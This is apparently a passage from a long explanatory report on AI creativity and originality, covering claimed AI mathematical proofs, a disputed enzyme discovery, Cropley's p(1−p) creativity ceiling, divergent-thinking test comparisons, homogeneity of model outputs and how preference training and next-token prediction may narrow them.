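OpenAI has disclosed little about the model behind its results. The Pioneer reports that the model had been in training since late August and was significantly better at mathematics than GPT-6 Astra. With the October manuscripts, OpenAI released summaries of some of the model's reasoning and estimates of the computation it used, but not the prompts. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. Tao similarly complains that companies rarely disclose the approaches their models tried without success, even though failed approaches often lead to later discoveries.

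Without such records, nobody outside the company can tell whether the decisive ideas came from pretraining, RL or the agents' long search.

### Outside mathematics

Biology has no proof checker, so claims of discovery there are harder to settle. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. But a research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to the *New York Times*.

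The dispute is about what people contributed, so it would remain even if everyone agreed that the enzyme system is real and new to the literature. A model's answer can be a more developed version of the user's own unpublished idea, and only a full record of the conversation would show which parts the model added.

Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), tested agents on questions from two unpublished AI papers. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers judged the results and rejected both. Another run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two cases can't support a general conclusion, and the judges had already answered the questions in their own way. The agents could evidently carry out the experiments, so the judges probably objected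 to the choice of experiments or the conclusions.

The contrast with mathematics fits Sutton's view of mathematics as a special case, but it fits Wei's verifier's law equally well.

### New ideas or new uses of old ones?

Most of the results that experts have confirmed are easy to place among Boden's three kinds of creativity.

| Result | Where the question came from | Closest kind |
|---|---|---|
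| 4×4 matrix multiplication in 48 steps | Researchers at DeepMind | Exploratory, a better method of a known type |
| Navier–Stokes blow-up with a force | Clay's list | Probably exploratory, a new construction for an old question |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | A long-standing problem | Combinational, with unexpected links between known ideas |
| Yang–Mills existence | Clay's list | Exploratory, building on Balaban's techniques |
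| Riemann hypothesis | A long-standing problem, which Alpöge chose | Unclear until people understand the proof |

None of these results is clearly transformational, though the Riemann proof may turn out to be. Tao said in March that mathematicians prize the problem partly because they expect a solution to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The quasi-Riemann proof made much progress using only such connections. If the full proof contains a new concept, no one has yet found it in the 17 million lines of code.

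People chose the question in every row of the table, though the October manuscripts may include exceptions. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. They suggested that the model had posed these itself. OpenAI did not respond when the magazine asked about this. Even if the mathematicians are right, this would not be enough to show that the model can tell which questions are worth answering, because a program can easily generate thousands of them.

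The collective-knowledge ceiling no longer holds in mathematics, at least for systems that combine a language model with extensive search and an exact check. The quasi-Riemann proof is probably the clearest counterexample, because specialists have worked through it and say it surprised them. The same results refute the best-contributor ceiling on these problems, which the best mathematicians had tried and failed to solve for decades. They do not refute Silver and Sutton's narrower claim that imitation alone is not enough.

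The human-judgement ceiling is harder to assess. Experts cannot yet follow the Riemann proof, but they accept it because they trust the checkers, so it is not a case of good work that competent judges rated poorly. When Lee's colleague said he would have binned a manuscript, he was objecting that it was unintelligible. The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis would come closer to such a case if it holds up. Most researchers had assumed the hypothesis was true, so a panel of them might well have given low marks to a model that set out to refute it. A proof checker would accept a valid refutation whatever the experts expected.

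## Are models' ideas and stories as original as people's?

Short stories and ideas for new products can't be checked the way a proof can, so researchers who compare models' work with people's rely on ratings or on automatic measures of how varied the wording is. People can dispute both. David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation at the University of South Australia, instead claims to have calculated the limit on models' creativity.

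### Cropley's formula

In November 2025, Cropley argued that language models cannot rise above amateur creativity. Dolan (2025), in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*, sets out the reasoning. Cropley takes the probability p that a model gives to a word as the measure of its effectiveness, or how well it fits, and 1 − p as the measure of its novelty. Then

creativity = effectiveness × novelty = p(1 − p)

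After "The cat sat on the", the word "mat" fits well but is unsurprising, while "growling cloud" is surprising but makes little sense. If p measures how well a continuation fits and 1 − p measures how surprising it is, their product is at most 0.25, when p is 0.5. Cropley places this value at the boundary between everyday and professional creativity on a scale that psychologists use for people. In a news release from the University of South Australia (2025), he says that models "can never reach professional or expert standards under current design principles".

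The arithmetic is correct, but the limit comes entirely from assuming that novelty equals one minus effectiveness. Two numbers that add up to 1 never have a product above 0.25. A model also assigns a probability to every word in Shakespeare, so the same formula would give his writing a creativity score of at most 0.25. People score higher only because Cropley allows their effectiveness and novelty to both be high.

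The probability of each word is also a poor guide to the value of a whole work. "To be, or not to be" contains four different words, all very common. A sentence of 20 words, each with a probability of 0.5, has a probability of about one in a million. If the formula were applied to the whole sentence instead of its words, it would give the sentence almost no effectiveness, however good it was. A story can also have an original plot even if the next word is predictable at nearly every point.

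The argument is weakest for systems that have an evaluator. AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would play move 37, so the formula would give the move a creativity of about 0.0001. But AlphaGo's search measured the move's effectiveness separately and found it high. RL can also make a model give a 99% probability to a solution that no person has written. Under the formula, that solution would count as unoriginal because the model gives it a high probability, even though novelty depends on what people have already done. Dolan notes that Cropley's theory assumes simple sampling and lists RL among the questions for future research.

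Cropley also cites tests in which AI stories and solutions ranked between the 40th and 50th percentiles of human work. Even if the formula is wrong, these tests would support the claim that AI can't exceed the average human contributor, but other comparisons give quite different results.

### Ten unrelated words

The largest comparison uses the Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten words that are as different from each other as possible. Jay Olson, who developed the test, gives "galaxy, velvet, hurricane" as a creative start and "cat, dog, hamster" as a more ordinary one in University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most*. A program represents each word as a list of numbers, based on which other words appear near it in a large body of text, and calculates how similar each pair is. The score is

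100 × (1 − average similarity)

so ten words with an average similarity of 0.2 score 80. People who do well on this test also tend to do well on other tests of creativity.

Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, compared models with 100,000 people. GPT-4 scored above the human average, and Google's GeminiPro about matched it. At a temperature of 1.5, GPT-4 averaged 85.6, higher than 72% of the human scores. The researchers then tested a wider range of models released between January 2023 and June 2025. Several beat the average person, but none reached the average of the top half of people, and the gap to the top tenth was larger.

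A model can score below the average of the top half of people and still outscore most people, because that average is at about the 79th percentile if scores follow a normal distribution. The comparison is also uneven, because the researchers selected the best people by their scores on this same test but averaged all 500 of each model's answers. The top tenth of people must include some who were lucky, and the top tenth of a model's answers would also beat its average. It would be fairer to choose creative people with one test and compare them with models on another.

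Newer models have not clearly improved on these scores. Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, gave the task to 35 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and collected 700 answers from each. Their 26,585 human participants averaged 80.9. Their regression coefficients imply that OpenAI's five models averaged about 77, Anthropic's two about 79, and the one Kimi model about 83. So whether a model beats the average person depends on the model, and perhaps on details of the test.

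Zhuo and colleagues report diminishing returns to size, but their fitted curve peaks at roughly 100 billion parameters and then falls. This is weak evidence that size itself is harmful, because the researchers had to guess the sizes of the OpenAI and Anthropic models, and large models may also differ from small ones in design and post-training.

It is unclear whether the test measures creativity in machines at all. A program that picks random words from a dictionary might score respectably without any understanding of the task, so Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) used such a program as a baseline in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*. When they also took appropriateness into account, smaller models often scored as the most creative, while more advanced models gave more appropriate but less novel answers.

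### Longer answers and more time

Tests with longer answers are also inconclusive. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues measured how widely word meanings ranged within haikus and film synopses. People's writing ranged more widely than GPT-4's, but the human writers were probably more skilled than average. In a newer study, Zhuo and colleagues applied a similar measure to synopses of 250 films. People scored 72.6, and estimates from the regression are about 73.2 for OpenAI's models and 72.6 for Anthropic's. But the films were real, so the models may have remembered their plots, and varied vocabulary doesn't make a plot original.

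Experts have judged models less favourably. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues cite a study in which models' short stories passed a set of creative-writing tests three to ten times less often than professional writers' stories did. That study used older models.

People's scores also depend on how much time they have and what instructions they get. In the Alternate Uses Task, participants think of unusual uses for something like a brick. *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI* repeated an earlier comparison that had favoured chatbots, but gave people more time and better instructions. The chatbots still had better ideas on average, but their lead in best ideas was no longer statistically significant. The best idea matters more than the average to someone who needs only one good idea.

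### One answer or a million

A model's answers can be good individually but the same for everyone. In the ten-word test, GPT-4 included "microscope" in 70% of its lists, and GPT-4-turbo included "ocean" in more than 90%. People's most common word, "car", appeared in 1.4% of their lists. Two lists from GPT-4 would therefore both contain "microscope" about half the time, whereas two people's lists would both contain "car" about once in 5,000 pairs. For culture, the comparison that matters is between a model and a population, because millions of people use the same few models, even though asking one model 500 times is arguably more like asking one forgetful person 500 times than asking 500 people.

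Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found a similar trade-off in a 2024 experiment on short fiction. Access to AI ideas made individual stories more creative. But the stories written with AI were more similar to each other than the stories people wrote alone, as Axios' *Study* (2025) reports. Each writer had a reason to accept the help, even though it made the stories less varied as a group.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether models give similar answers to open-ended requests. They took 100 requests from real conversations and sampled 50 answers to each from each of 25 models. To compare the answers' meanings, they used another model to turn each answer into a list of numbers. A similarity of 1 means that two answers are identical by this measure. For a single model, the average similarity between answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases.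 Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself".

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar good, varied answers would be. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of model answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Their typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so they were more alike than pairs with different ideas, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question.

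Schaeffer and colleagues don't dispute that models concentrate on a few ideas. They asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time and found a river in 80.5% of 750 answers. Of the 617 answers that offered just one metaphor, 85% used a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and nobody has measured how often they would do so if asked the same thing. The researchers tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them.

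### How training on preferences can narrow a model's output

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model that predicts which answers people prefer. Suppose a base model offers ten equally good metaphors, each 10% of the time, and the reward model scores one of them 0.3 higher than the others. If the penalty for departing from the base model, β, is 0.1, ideal training would raise that metaphor's share from 10% to 69%. If β is 0.04, its share would rise to 99.5%. If the reward model had scored all ten equally, their shares would not have changed. In this example, training turns a small scoring error into a large loss of variety.

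Jiang and colleagues found evidence that reward models make this kind of error. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the averages with the scores of six reward models. The scores matched the averages clearly less well for answers that people rated about equally good, and for answers on which people disagreed. A reward model may therefore favour one answer over others that people, on average, like just as much.

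This does not prove that preference training caused the sameness. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier studies that identify it as one factor, along with synthetic data and training text that lacks variety, but they don't settle why different companies' models resemble each other. The companies may use much of the same text, or train on the output of each other's models. Nakajima and colleagues offer preference training only as a hypothesis. Developers could test that hypothesis by giving a model the same open-ended requests before and after each stage of training, and comparing its answers with ones known to come from people.

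### Getting more varied answers

The simplest way to make a model's output more varied is to raise the temperature. GPT-4 repeated fewer words in the ten-word test as the temperature rose, and its score improved. But according to Neuroscience News, the output soon becomes gibberish as the temperature rises further. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which keeps the output more coherent at high temperatures by discarding tokens that are much less probable than the most probable one. Even then, 61% of pairs of answers had a similarity above 0.8.

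Changing the request may work better. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to think of the metaphor that most models would produce and then avoid it. Among the answers that a model could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. A measure of how many independent ways the answers varied nearly tripled under the poet instruction. However, the effective number of ideas, which gives common ideas more weight than rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and the difference was not statistically significant. The share of answers that could not be classified also roughly doubled, so the new instructions may have produced more new ideas than the count shows, or they may just have made the writing more obscure.

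Asking several models instead of one may help less than expected, because their answers overlap. In the Axios article, the innovation researcher Christian Terwiesch recommends asking a chatbot for several ideas at once and telling it to make them different. He also suggests combining them with your own ideas and other people's.

### Does next-token training make planning harder?

Preference training may explain some of the sameness, but next-token prediction could also be a problem. Consider the riddle "What do a river and a city have in common? A bank." Its author probably thought of the word "bank" first and then looked for two things that have one. During training, a model has the correct earlier words every time it predicts the next one. It can therefore learn to solve the riddle by predicting "bank" from "river" and "city", without learning to choose a hidden connection before it writes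 the first noun.

In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) built small artificial tasks that require this kind of choice. Some tasks ask for new connections in an abstract network of facts, as in wordplay, analogies and some research. Others ask for new patterns that obey certain rules, as in designing mathematics problems or proteins. The two types correspond roughly to Boden's combinational and exploratory creativity. Because the researchers control the training data and the rules, they can check whether an output is valid and whether the model copied it.

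They found that next-token training was short-sighted and led to too much memorising. Two methods that train a model on many tokens together produced more varied and original output:

- **Teacherless training** hides the correct earlier tokens, so the model has to predict a whole stretch of text at once. It can no longer get the last word of the riddle from the nouns before it.
- **Diffusion models** start with noise in place of the text and improve the whole passage over several rounds, so the end can influence the beginning.

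Nagarajan and colleagues also tested seed-conditioning, which gives the model random input before it starts writing. Temperature sampling instead makes a new random choice at every token, and a model that has not settled on a connection has to keep several possible ones open as it writes. With seed-conditioning, different seeds can lead to different ideas, and the model can then follow each idea consistently. This method worked about as well as temperature sampling, and better in some conditions.

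If these results carry over to large models, part of the limit on originality comes from how developers train models and sample from them, and a better method could produce more original work from the same human text. But the tasks are deliberately minimal, and large models have ways around the problem. A model that writes a plan first can choose "bank" in the plan and then write the riddle to fit, much as writing down the intermediate step helped in Abreu and colleagues' experiment. RL that scores complete answers also rewards planning ahead, which next-token prediction may not do.

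### Research ideas before and after the experiment

Si and colleagues ran a large study in which reviewers judged research ideas without knowing whether they came from experts or a language model system. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), for each topic the system searched the literature, generated 4,000 rough ideas, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Reviewers rated the system's ideas as more novel than the experts'. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) reports that in early findings like these, models' ideas were perceived as highly novel but were often less feasible or less well grounded.

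In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea from either an expert or the system. Reviewers then scored the finished projects. The table shows how the average scores changed.

| Measure | Change for the model's ideas | Change for the experts' ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
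| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before the experiments, reviewers expected the model's ideas to be more effective than the experts', scoring them 6.00 to 4.83. Afterwards the experts' ideas scored higher, 4.78 to 4.13, though the difference was not statistically significant. The model's advantage had disappeared, but 43 projects were too few to show that its ideas were worse. The system dates from mid-2025 or earlier, and a newer one might do better.

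The reviewers' forecasts were about right on average for the experts' ideas but much too optimistic for the model's. One possible reason is that the system kept the highest-ranked of thousands of ideas, which favours ideas that look better than they are. If human reviewers like the same features that the ranking model scores highly, they will overrate the same ideas. The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, since an experiment doesn't change how new an idea is. Poor results may have influenced the reviewers, or they may have seen from the finished project that the idea was closer to existing work than the proposal had suggested.

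Silver and Sutton worry that human raters will reject unfamiliar ideas that would have worked. In this study, raters made the opposite mistake and favored ideas that turned out to be less effective than they looked. Both mistakes support Silver and Sutton's case for scoring ideas by results. Si and colleagues suggest training models to predict how experiments will turn out, and using the results of real experiments to improve the next round of ideas. The second suggestion is close to learning from experience in Sutton's sense, but it currently takes a lot of labor, because 43 researchers had to carry out 43 ideas to produce one score for each.
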